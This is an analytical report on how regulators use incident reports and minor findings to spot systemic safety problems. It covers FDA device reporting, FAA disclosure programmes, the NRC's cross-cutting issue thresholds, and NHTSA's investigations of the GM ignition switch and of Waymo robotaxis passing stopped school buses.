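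For about two decades, other device reports reached the FDA but not its public database, MAUDE. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting Program, the FDA granted 108 exemptions that let manufacturers file quarterly summaries instead of individual reports. MedTech Dive puts the total at more than six million reports between 1997 and June 2019. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 had been reported through the programme. The programme covered about 100 devices, including surgical staplers and breathing machines, although manufacturers still had to report deaths in MAUDE. The FDA then ended the programme and published the reports.

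The FDA had intended the programme for "well-known and well-characterized events", according to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019). This makes sense if reports are meant to reveal new hazards, because another report of a familiar fault adds little. But someone looking for a systemic lapse needs to know how many times the fault has happened, and doctors and researchers who relied on MAUDE could not see this. For example, manufacturers of breast implants had reported more than 350,000 apparent injuries through summaries, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists).

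### Whether to punish what people report

Regulators disagree about whether to use reports as grounds for punishment. The main argument against it is that people will stop reporting. The US Federal Railroad Administration learned that many railway workers were hiding injuries, or refusing treatment that would make an injury reportable, because they feared harassment or discipline. Some supervisors came under pressure to discourage reports. *Conclusions*, which quotes this account, adds that legal protection is not always enough. In a small team, colleagues who know who was on duty can often work out who filed a confidential report.

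Aviation regulators offer protection to people who report problems. Under the US Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees can report possible violations to their employer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without fear that either will use the report to punish them. The reports leave out identifying details. According to *Conclusions*, people often attribute the success of aviation reporting to pilots' fear that a colleague or a tracking system has already recorded their mistake. A pilot who reports the mistake gains limited protection in any investigation that follows. If this explanation is right, immunity works partly because pilots who keep quiet still risk punishment, so it may work less well where nobody else is likely to notice the event.

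Critics answer that protecting people who report incidents can become an amnesty. In 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) a potentially valuable safety tool, but found that poor guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse, according to AIN's *DOT IG ASAP needs work* (2009). Safety+Health's *OIG* reports that the inspector general later found that a similar programme for air traffic controllers made it harder for the FAA to discipline or remove unsafe workers who had reported their own part in a serious event.

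No-blame reporting can also hide causes. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London found that investigators had given driver error as the cause of about 85% of cases in which a train passed a red signal. Cullen thought the no-blame culture may have contributed, because drivers who did not fear punishment readily accepted responsibility and investigators looked no further. He recommended a culture in which people can report without fear but still face blame where it is justified.

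The best evidence on repeat offenders comes from a programme for companies rather than individuals. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline could avoid a civil penalty by reporting its own violation. The FAA had to be satisfied that:

- The airline reported the violation immediately after detecting it, and normally before the FAA learned of it by other means.
- The violation was inadvertent and did not call the airline's qualifications into question.
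- The airline stopped the violation immediately and was developing a lasting remedy, which it would then audit itself.
- An approved manager submitted the report.

In 2008 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure the airline had kept them from recurring. The FAA then required senior managers to approve accepting and closing each disclosure. The office's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) examined whether this had solved the problem. The auditors visited ten airlines, interviewed 53 FAA inspectors and reviewed 110 disclosures.

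At eight of the ten FAA offices, inspectors typically relied on experience and memory to recognise repeated violations. But at four offices, one of the principal inspectors had changed three times within three years. A new inspector at a major airline accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Another airline disclosed 31 violations of the rules on flying with inoperative equipment over five years, but aimed most of its remedies at the individuals involved.

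Follow-up was also weak. For 77 of the 110 disclosures, the FAA's records contained no details of an inspection or other follow-up. One airline missed a mandatory battery inspection, promised to upgrade its maintenance software, failed to make the necessary changes and missed another inspection. Even after the second disclosure, the FAA's inspectors did not know that the airline had failed to make the changes. Three airlines had not done the required self-audits. A separate audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Program and Data Limitations Impede the Effectiveness of FAA's Hazardous Materials*, found that the FAA also lacked an adequate framework for running its disclosure programme for hazardous materials.

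Supporters of leniency can reply that these were failures of follow-up, and that the disclosures gave the FAA information it might never have obtained otherwise. The auditors considered the programme an important source of safety improvements. One airline disclosed that it had flown an aircraft with an expired battery. It traced the mistake to its system for tracking parts, corrected the system and reported no further such incidents. A fine might have encouraged a quicker remedy, but it might also have discouraged the airline from disclosing the problem. The audit cannot show whether fines would have worked better, because it did not compare airlines that faced penalties with airlines that avoided them. It also left out airlines with ten or fewer closed disclosures, which might have been the safest or the least honest about their problems.

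Confidentiality makes repeated violations harder to detect. The FAA did not allow inspectors to enter identifying details from disclosures into its other inspection databases, so they could not easily connect a disclosure with what they later found at the airline. At the time of the audit, the FAA was also planning to let some employee reports (ASAP reports) replace company disclosures, so that airlines would not have to handle the same event twice. This would have reduced the number of disclosures without any improvement in safety. Because inspectors had no access to ASAP reports for analysing trends, they would also have had fewer records in which to find a pattern.

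The auditors recommended that airlines record the root cause of each violation and whether it came from an individual or a systemic problem, and that inspectors check these findings. This would make repeated violations easier to see without removing the protection for reporting them. The FAA could then reserve penalties for airlines that fail to carry out promised remedies, so that disclosing a violation for the first time would be less risky than ignoring its cause.

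## Whether small findings predict serious decline: the US nuclear record

Regulators count small failures partly because they expect them to predict larger ones. Since 2006, inspectors at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have recorded an organisational cause for most minor findings at nuclear plants, and NRC staff have checked whether plants with many such findings later got worse.

### Davis-Besse and the choice of an indirect measure

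The present system dates from the 2002 discovery of damage to the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had failed to confirm that the operator was keeping its commitment to control corrosion. Investigators concluded that the root cause was a weak safety culture (safety culture is the values and habits that determine how much an organisation prioritises safety). *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports that the NRC already had guidance on inspecting how plants handled employees' concerns, but that this guidance had not led inspectors to the problems at Davis-Besse.

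In 2004 the commissioners who head the NRC considered how to watch for the same weakness elsewhere, and rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a regular inspection of it. They told staff to rely on inspectors' observations and other information the agency already had, and not to survey plant workers. Benner, Collins and colleagues (2013) explain in *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment* that one of the main objections to regulating safety culture directly was that judgements about it are subjective.

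The staff therefore built on three existing "cross-cutting areas". The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* brochure explains that they have this name because they can affect every aspect of plant safety:

- Human performance covers decisions, resources, the coordination of work and the way people carry it out.
- Problem identification and resolution covers how well the company finds and corrects its own faults and learns from experience.
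- Safety-conscious work environment covers whether workers feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

### From one finding to a cross-cutting issue

The method has five steps:

1. An inspector writes a finding about a failure that is more than minor. About 99% of the results that feed into the NRC's assessments are green, the lowest of the four grades.
2. The inspector tags the finding with the organisational cause that contributed most to it. Until May 2026 there were 23 tags: 14 for human performance, six for problem resolution and three for the work environment.
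3. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office adds up the tags for the whole site over the previous 12 months.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, the site has a "cross-cutting theme", and the NRC tells the company in a letter.
5. If the theme persists for long enough, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue".

Suppose one technician leaves a valve in the wrong position, another uses an out-of-date drawing and a third skips a test. Each finding may be green, and the three may involve different equipment and different rules. But if the inspector tags all three as failures to follow procedures, they count together.

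Inspectors tagged about 80% of green findings every year from 2007 to 2021. McKenna takes this stability as a sign that inspectors understand the system, but it does not show that they chose the right tags. Two inspectors could each tag 80% of their findings and disagree about most of the causes. People who spoke to Benner and colleagues described inspectors choosing tags to make a plant reach the threshold or to keep it from doing so. Many events also have several causes, and a single tag, like a form with one box for the root cause, cannot record them all.

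A cross-cutting issue carries no penalty, but under the current rule the NRC must follow it up. If the issue is still open at the next assessment letter, the NRC may ask the company for a written response, a meeting or an independent assessment of its safety culture. If that fails, senior officials may meet the company's board. Benner and colleagues could find no regulatory action for the NRC to take if a company left an issue uncorrected for years but had no other serious findings.

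### The Action Matrix

The NRC uses a separate table, the Action Matrix, to place each plant in one of five columns of oversight based on its findings and performance indicators. The table below shows the main criteria in effect since May 2026. The inspection hours come from Benner and colleagues (2013).

| Column | Results that put a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Normal inspections |
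| 2 | Other white results | The company analyses the causes, and the NRC adds about 40 hours of inspection per white result, up to 80 |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader analysis by the company and about 200 extra hours |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | An improvement plan, about 3,000 extra hours and possibly an order |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

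No number of green findings moves a plant out of Column 1. One industry representative told Benner and colleagues that 75 green findings at a plant seemed acceptable, while a single white one drew far more pressure. The cross-cutting programme is therefore the NRC's main way of responding to many small findings together, apart from the separate follow-up of certain violations.

Until 2015, two white results in the same "cornerstone" (one of seven areas of safety, such as emergency preparedness) put a plant in Column 3. The NRC then raised the number to three, and since May 2026 white results alone, however many, no longer put a plant there.

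### How the thresholds rose

The NRC has also made it harder for findings to add up to a cross-cutting issue. The table covers human performance and problem resolution, and its last column gives the smallest number of findings that could open an issue.

| Period | What opens an issue | Smallest number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2015 | Four findings with the same tag in a year, if the regional office is also concerned about the company's ability to deal with them | 4 |
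| 2015 to May 2026 | Six findings with the same tag in a year, or 20 in human performance, or 12 in problem resolution, at three successive reviews | 12 with the same tag, or 40 or 24 in the whole area |
| Since 14 May 2026 | 20 findings in human performance in a year, or 12 in problem resolution, at three successive reviews | 40 or 24 |

The minimum doubles because the first and third of three successive reviews have no months in common. Each review covers 12 months and reviews take place every six months, so three of them cover two years. A site must therefore have at least 20 human-performance findings in each of those years.

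The 2015 thresholds followed an internal review in 2014, which concluded that four findings were too few. Companies could reach that number before they had time to address the first ones. Requiring three successive reviews gives them that time and filters out sites that had one bad year by chance. However, a site with a real weakness can operate for up to two years before the NRC opens an issue, although the company receives letters about the theme in the meantime.

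The NRC's May 2023 rule still had two routes to a theme, through a single tag or through the total for an area. The 2026 rule removed the single-tag route. A site now has a theme only if it has at least 20 human-performance findings or at least 12 problem-resolution findings within the 12 months, and an issue opens at the third successive review with the same theme.

The NRC treats work-environment findings differently because they are rare. From 2007 to 2021, inspectors used a work-environment tag only three times, at Peach Bottom, Watts Bar and Wolf Creek. One finding within 18 months is enough for a theme if the problem affects more than one person. A formal letter from the NRC about workers being afraid to speak up, or serious enforcement action over discrimination against someone who did, is also enough. The NRC normally opens an issue at the fourth successive review, but the regional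 office can hold back if the company has made enough progress.

### What the tags predicted

The tags seem to reflect how plants are run. Benner and colleagues describe an NRC analysis of a 2010 survey of plant workers by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Plants where workers rated managers better for taking responsibility for safety had fewer tagged findings (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Plants with better-rated supervisors also had fewer human errors (−0.40). But the analysis compared results from the same year, so it could not show whether a weak culture came before the findings.

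For its 2023 review, the NRC took plants in Column 1, counted their tags in one year and checked whether they had moved to a column with closer oversight the next. The review used data from 2007 to 2021 and looked separately at the plants with the most tags, roughly the top tenth.

| Tags in one year | Moved to closer oversight the next year | Stayed in Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more for human performance | 42.4% | 57.6% |
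| Fewer than 14 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Six or more for problem resolution | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Fewer than six | 17.0% | 83.0% |

Plants with many human-performance tags were about 2.4 times as likely to move as the others, and those with many problem-resolution tags were about 2.5 times as likely. McKenna reports that these associations were statistically significant. They are the best evidence from the NRC that accumulated small findings are a warning sign.

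The warning is weak for any particular plant, because more than half of the flagged plants did not decline the next year. It also misses most declines. Suppose 100 plants are in Column 1 and ten are flagged for human performance. At the rates in the table, about four of the ten would leave Column 1 the next year, but so would about 16 of the other 90. The flag would have identified only about a fifth of the plants that declined. An inspector could reasonably use it to decide where to look first, but not to decide which plants to leave alone.

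The review also used a low threshold for decline. A single white result could move a plant out of Column 1, and the team treated anything above green as significant. Between 2006 and the review, only five plants reached Column 4 or the special regime for troubled plants that have shut down, too few for a statistical test. The figures therefore show that many green findings tend to come before a white one or worse, but not how well the tags predict a failure like the one at Davis-Besse.

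Inspectors may also influence both sides of the comparison, since those who look harder will write more green findings and may be more likely to find a white one. The review contains a hint of this. The NRC sometimes sends a special team to a plant after an event, and the plants most likely to receive one were in the second-highest fifth for tags or complaints from workers, not the highest. McKenna suggests that officials who already had doubts about a plant may have been readier to send a team when the decision was close.

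Changes over time could also explain part of the difference. Inspectors wrote far more findings before 2015 than in the years just after, so many of the plants with 14 or more tags probably reached that count in the earlier period. If moves to closer oversight were also more common then, some of the difference would be due to the period rather than to how well the plants performed. Comparing plants within each year would remove this problem.

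### Why the 2014 review found no correlation

The April 2014 review, however, found no correlation between having an open cross-cutting issue and a plant's performance in the Action Matrix. Some companies also had several issues over several reviews without appearing to do anything meaningful about them.

The two reviews tested different things. In 2014 the NRC looked at whether it had declared an issue at a plant, which depended on four findings with exactly the same tag and on the regional office's judgement. The 2023 team counted all the tags in an area and concentrated on the plants with the most. The western office had declared an issue at nearly all its plants at some point, so an issue there did little to distinguish good plants from bad ones. A raw total avoids the regional office's judgement, but it still depends on how readily inspectors write findings.

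Successful warnings could also have hidden a correlation. If a company corrects its problems after the NRC opens an issue, the plant will not decline, and the issue will look like a false alarm. The NRC could not tell how often this happened. The 2023 figures have the same uncertainty, since some flagged plants may have stayed in Column 1 because somebody acted on the tags.

### The fall in findings

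The NRC based its 2015 thresholds on findings from 2009 to 2013. The number of green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, before rising again from 2021. Staff concluded that the number fell mainly because inspectors had begun to put more emphasis on risk when deciding whether a problem was important enough to record as a finding.

This made the thresholds much harder to reach. If stricter screening removed three-quarters of the findings at a site that used to have 24 human-performance findings a year, the site would have six, far below the threshold of 20, even if its staff made as many mistakes as before. The proportion of findings with a tag stayed at about 80%, so the number of tags must have fallen roughly as fast as the number of findings.

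Some NRC staff thought the fall also showed that plants had become safer over two decades, as other indicators had improved too. They saw no need for the NRC to strengthen its oversight of safety culture. But in its own analysis, the agency found that the fall was not readily attributable to better performance overall, or to better safety culture in particular.

By the 2023 review, the NRC had opened no issues in human performance or problem resolution since the 2015 change. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, reported one recent issue in human performance and one in the work environment. Sites had reached the threshold for a theme 18 times since 2015, 12 times through the total for an area and six through a single tag. Under the original threshold of four findings with the same tag, there would have been 89 themes.

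Half of those 89 would have lasted only one review, and only two companies would have had the same theme for more than two reviews in a row. NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting their problems without the NRC having to raise an issue. That may be true, but some of the improvement may have been chance, as with the mines that received warning letters. Stricter screening could also have made themes disappear sooner. To learn whether the companies had corrected anything, the NRC would have to compare the themes with what inspectors later saw at the sites.

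### Plants that declined despite the warnings

The 2023 team also studied the five worst cases since 2006: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. Intensive inspections at each plant had found weaknesses in several aspects of safety culture. The team concluded that in every case it reviewed, the NRC's failure to get the company to act early had contributed to the decline.

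At Browns Ferry, the NRC identified and reported the warning signs. It kept cross-cutting issues open for a long time and used every option the programme allowed, but the plant did not make lasting improvements. At Pilgrim, the regional office identified two themes and decided, in line with the rules, not to declare a cross-cutting issue. The plant later reached Column 4 because the company took too long to deal with two white performance indicators.

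Inspectors missed a chance to look deeper in 2008, when two plants with cross-cutting issues entered Column 3. They could have evaluated the plants' safety culture themselves, but they decided that the companies had already identified the relevant weaknesses. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010. By 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under the NRC's special regime for troubled plants that have shut down.

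These cases show that detection was only part of the problem, but they cannot show how reliable the signs were, because the team started with plants that had failed and looked back for warnings. McKenna acknowledges that some declines had seemed sudden and that the signs became apparent only in hindsight. Many plants that never declined probably had similar signs in their files. The statistical comparison includes those plants, so it is a better guide to how reliable the signs were.

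The record after intensive intervention is more encouraging. None of the five plants that had an NRC safety-culture assessment while in Column 4 later returned to Column 3 or 4. The sample is small, and such plants also received thousands of hours of inspection and had to carry out improvement plans, so the assessment may not be the main reason.

Early action can also work. After the NRC raised a concern about one plant's radiation protection department, the company investigated and found that the department's staff did not feel free to speak up. It took corrective action, and a follow-up inspection found that the atmosphere had improved before any decline in the department's performance. A specific concern about one department gave the company a much clearer idea of what to fix than a total of 20 tags would have.

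### The dispute over earlier intervention

The 2023 team thought the higher threshold for Column 3 had left a gap. Before 2015, a plant with two white results in one cornerstone entered Column 3, where inspectors had to decide whether to examine its safety culture themselves. After the change, such a plant stayed in Column 2, where inspectors only had to confirm that the company had considered safety culture. The staff paper proposing the change focused on the combined risk from several white results and contained no sign that the staff had considered the effect on safety culture.

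Two sites fell into this gap. Both had unusually many human-performance tags and reached the threshold for a theme, but neither had an issue. Both were in Column 2 several times between 2016 and 2021. One was Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where inspectors had recorded concerns about safety culture as early as 2016. After three white results in the same cornerstone in four years, it received a yellow one and entered Column 3 in 2020. The team thought an earlier assessment might have prevented this. However, Duane Arnold and Point Beach had entered Column 3 under the old threshold in 2013 without showing significant cultural weaknesses, and neither had since gone beyond Column 2. The extra scrutiny may have been unnecessary for plants like these.

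Some staff and managers disagreed with the team, arguing that the NRC had deliberately raised the threshold for all its stronger responses, including a closer look at safety culture, because white results are of fairly low importance. Inspectors in Column 2 also had some way to consider culture, since their instructions were to look for shared causes when a plant had several white results, and these could include cultural ones. That leaves open whether checking the company's own analysis is enough when that analysis may suffer from the same weakness as the rest of the organisation.

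The team recommended letting inspectors make an independent assessment in Column 2 if circumstances justified it, and giving them better training. It also wanted to expand an existing inspection of whether workers feel free to speak up to cover all aspects of safety culture. One option was to inspect every plant this way every two or three years, taking about 60 to 80 inspection hours each time. That would have revived an idea the commissioners had rejected in 2004. Senior managers proposed an alternative requiring fewer resources, in which officials would discuss any cultural concerns with companies after their quarterly reviews. In October 2024 the NRC added guidance to those reviews on what to do when such a concern arises.

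### Fewer tags and fewer ways to add up

The next changes simplified the programme. A 2024 law required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and a presidential order in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The following month Gavrilas, the agency's most senior staff official, gave the commissioners three options: keep the cross-cutting programme as it was, replace the 23 tags with the three broad areas, or end the programme.

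The arguments for ending the programme were that green findings are of very low importance and that companies already monitor their own safety culture. Some inspectors also considered the programme ineffective because its thresholds were too high. Gavrilas countered that problems in the cross-cutting areas had often been the root cause of serious trouble at plants. Without the programme, the NRC would also lose the only part of its oversight process that tracks safety culture over time.

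Gavrilas recommended using the three broad areas, mainly to save the time inspectors and companies spent arguing over the right tag. The case for this is good, because people tend to agree more on broad categories and the 2023 team found its strongest associations using totals for whole areas. Gavrilas also suggested that the area totals were a stronger indicator because sites had reached the area thresholds twice as often as the single-tag threshold, but being reached more often does not necessarily make a threshold better at predicting decline.

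The drawback is that the totals give less information about causes. Under the old system, six findings that all came from workers ignoring procedures could form a theme. Now those six count toward the 20 human-performance findings that a theme requires, and the others might come from poor planning or a shortage of staff. Someone looking for a systemic lapse would have to reread the findings to see which ones share a cause.

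The predictive evidence also fits the new thresholds less well than the paper implied. Gavrilas cited the 2023 review as showing that plants that reached the thresholds for a theme were at least twice as likely to decline. But the groups that the review found more likely to decline started at 14 human-performance tags and six problem-resolution tags, while the new thresholds are 20 and 12. Plants above the new thresholds may be at even greater risk, but the published comparison does not show this. A problem-resolution threshold of 12 also leaves out many of the plants that the review identified as more likely to decline.

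The NRC adopted the three areas in its rule of May 2026, along with the changes to white results. Gavrilas had supported ending the accumulation of white results, noting that no plant had entered Column 3 that way since 2015. This is partly due to the 2015 change itself, since the two sites in the 2023 review would have entered Column 3 under the earlier threshold. Gavrilas accepted that some plants might now stay in Column 2 too long, but noted that the NRC can depart from the Action Matrix if it thinks a plant needs closer oversight.

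Not counting white findings that companies identify themselves has a clearer purpose, which is to reward companies for looking for faults before an event exposes them, as the exemption for old design faults does. Gavrilas estimated that about 20% of white findings between 2015 and 2024 would have qualified. However, a company with a series of serious faults could remain in Column 1 as long as it found each one itself.

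These changes will make the 2023 test harder to repeat, because the outcome it measured, a move out of Column 1, no longer means quite the same thing. Such moves may also have become less common, since 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026). If 5% of plants with few tags moved in a year, and plants with many tags were still 2.4 times as likely to move, only 12% of the plants with many tags would do so.

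## From a pattern of reports to a proven defect: road vehicles

When findings at a nuclear plant form a pattern, the NRC can send inspectors to look for the cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, cannot inspect every car on the road and relies mainly on what drivers and manufacturers report. NHTSA can use a pattern in those reports to decide what to investigate, but to force a recall, it has to show that the vehicles have a safety defect.

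### From signal to recall

After a signal, investigators in any industry have to do roughly the same things:

1. Remove duplicates, since a driver's complaint, a police report and a manufacturer's report may all describe one crash.
2. Read the written accounts, because the category may be wrong.
3. Ask the company for its own data, including similar events, the amount of exposure and any recent changes to the product.
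4. Test whether one cause could explain the events.
5. Decide whether to close the case, investigate further or require a remedy, and record the reasons.

No set number of reports triggers an NHTSA investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation screens complaints and other data, then chooses which problems to pursue. The target times below come from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

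| Type of investigation | Main question | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Could there be a safety defect? | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | Is the suspected defect real, and how serious is it? | 18 months |
| Recall query | Did an earlier recall solve the problem? | 8 months |

After a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA can close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. The manufacturer can also end the matter by recalling the vehicles. According to NHTSA's lawyers, if the manufacturer refuses, the agency must show that the problem is severe and show either how often it happens or what causes it. A frequent and severe failure can therefore justify a recall even if nobody has found the cause.

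### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, for example when the driver's knee hit the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recall eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the US. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

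NHTSA had been receiving reports about these models for more than a decade.

| Reports on the recalled models | Number | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from consumers, January 2003 to February 2014 | 9,266 | 72 mentioned an injury and 3 a death |
| GM's field reports from outside its dealerships, 2003 to 2013 | About 15,600 | Not given |
| GM's death and injury reports, 2003 to 2013 | About 2,000 | About 90 mentioned a death |

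These totals cover every kind of problem with the cars, so they do not show how many people reported the switch. But some reports described the defect exactly. In June 2005 a driver sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM about a Chevrolet Cobalt that had shut off three times. A service manager had reproduced the fault by knocking her keychain with his knee.

GM and NHTSA's contractors labelled reports of the fault inconsistently, which scattered the evidence. GM filed one employee's account under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another's under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the problem under "Steering". NHTSA's contractors put a 2003 complaint about the switch in a category for headlights.

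A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off while the car was moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. In February 2007, the trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and prevented the air bags from deploying. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June. Two employees of the defects office reviewed it, but neither noted the trooper's explanation. NHTSA's own crash investigators had raised the same possibility in a report they say they submitted in April. The defects office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed that report.

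In September 2007 a screener at NHTSA proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned it down in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel thought the air bags stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator also argued that the two models had about the same rate of air bag complaints as similar cars.

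Comparing rates was a reasonable check, but it covered only air bag complaints. The best evidence of the cause was in complaints about engines cutting out, which seemed to be a separate problem. Staff could connect the two only if they knew that turning the key disabled the air bags, and officials told the auditors that they had not understood the safety consequences of the faulty switch.

The panel asked staff to keep watching for new cases. The screener who had that job left in 2008, and nobody took it over. Another screener suggested reopening the proposal in 2010 but gave up after the air bag investigator found that the complaint rate was falling. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents in a newer file format that NHTSA's screening software could not read. As a result, before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 later field reports that may have concerned the switch.

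### What the auditors found at NHTSA

One NHTSA employee did the first screening of all complaints. In 2014 there were nearly 78,000, or about 330 each working day, and he spent half his time on other duties. He took seconds over each complaint and passed on about 10%. In 2013, the more senior screeners had to start recording their reasons. Between then and the GM recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the recalled models, and he passed on 27 of them, or 3%.

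The defects office also ran statistical tests on manufacturers' quarterly data, but it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like without defects, so it could not tell a real trend from chance. Staff who interpreted the tests told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.

NHTSA officials disagreed about how much evidence they needed to open an investigation. The head of screening expected a proposal to establish the rate of complaints, the severity of the problem and the faulty part or root cause. The agency's lawyers required only severity and one of the other two for a recall, so a screener could need more evidence to start an investigation than the agency needed for a recall. The director of the defects office did not think the root cause was necessary at this stage, but screeners had no detailed guidance on how much evidence to require.

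About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. One manager argued that NHTSA would lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that produced no results. With only 20 investigators, the office had good reason to be selective. But it turned down a proposal to investigate failing headlamps, which had drawn about 400 complaints, partly because officials doubted that the investigation would lead to a recall. In 2013 it declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate light vehicles and documented no reason for 18 of those 32. Without a reason on file, a later screener could not tell what new evidence would change the decision.

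The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so their work cannot show how much of the delay was NHTSA's fault. NHTSA started restructuring the defects office in 2016. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the agency had improved its data systems and its process for choosing cases, but it still had criticisms.

### Waymo and the school buses

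Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates self-driving taxis. On 22 September 2025, one of them came to a school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm while students were getting off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on one media report. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. In 2007, NHTSA had not opened an investigation of the Cobalt and the Ion despite 29 crashes and four deaths. One difference is that Waymo's Atlanta incident obviously violated a traffic rule, whereas people could offer innocent explanations for an air bag that did not deploy.

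School districts supplied most of the evidence of a pattern. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained video of all six (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week during the school year. It asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the district's letter and asked whether the company had a software fix and planned a recall.

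On 1 December the Austin district issued its 20th citation and released its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Two days later NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency told Waymo to count a complaint and a field report separately even if they described the same incident, and to give the vehicle, time and location for each. With those details, investigators can see who reported an incident and still count it only once.

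NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which it would need to calculate a rate. For each incident, it requested the software version, any involvement of remote staff, Waymo's view of the cause, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after. A company that fails to answer such a request promptly and fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

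Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. A taxi would stop for a bus, then drive on because the software wrongly determined that the taxi was in the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all and had already installed new software between 5 and 17 November, so no one had to bring them in.

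Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, fewer than the 25 incidents the two districts had reported by 20 November. Waymo counted only citations with one software cause, while the districts counted vehicles that passed a bus. Atlanta's count also went back to May, and any cases there before the August release must have had another cause.

### Whether the fix worked

The Austin district said that five of its incidents happened in November after Waymo had updated its software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). These incidents are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the vehicles may not have received it yet. The incidents after 17 November are stronger evidence. By late January 2026, Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the update, according to CBS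 News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating an incident that occurred two days later.

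A software fix for the August fault could not have prevented the remote assistant's mistake. An engineer might reasonably treat the two failures as separate problems, but to the school district, Waymo had broken the same rule again. They could still share a cause, such as too little testing of software and remote staff before deployment.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It also said it would examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says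 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

Violations continued after the fix, but it may still have made them less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September, when the faulty software was in wide use, to 17 November, and 25 in the 19 weeks from then to the end of March. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 1.3. Incidents per stopped bus the taxis met would be a better measure, because the weekly rate also depends on fleet size and school holidays.

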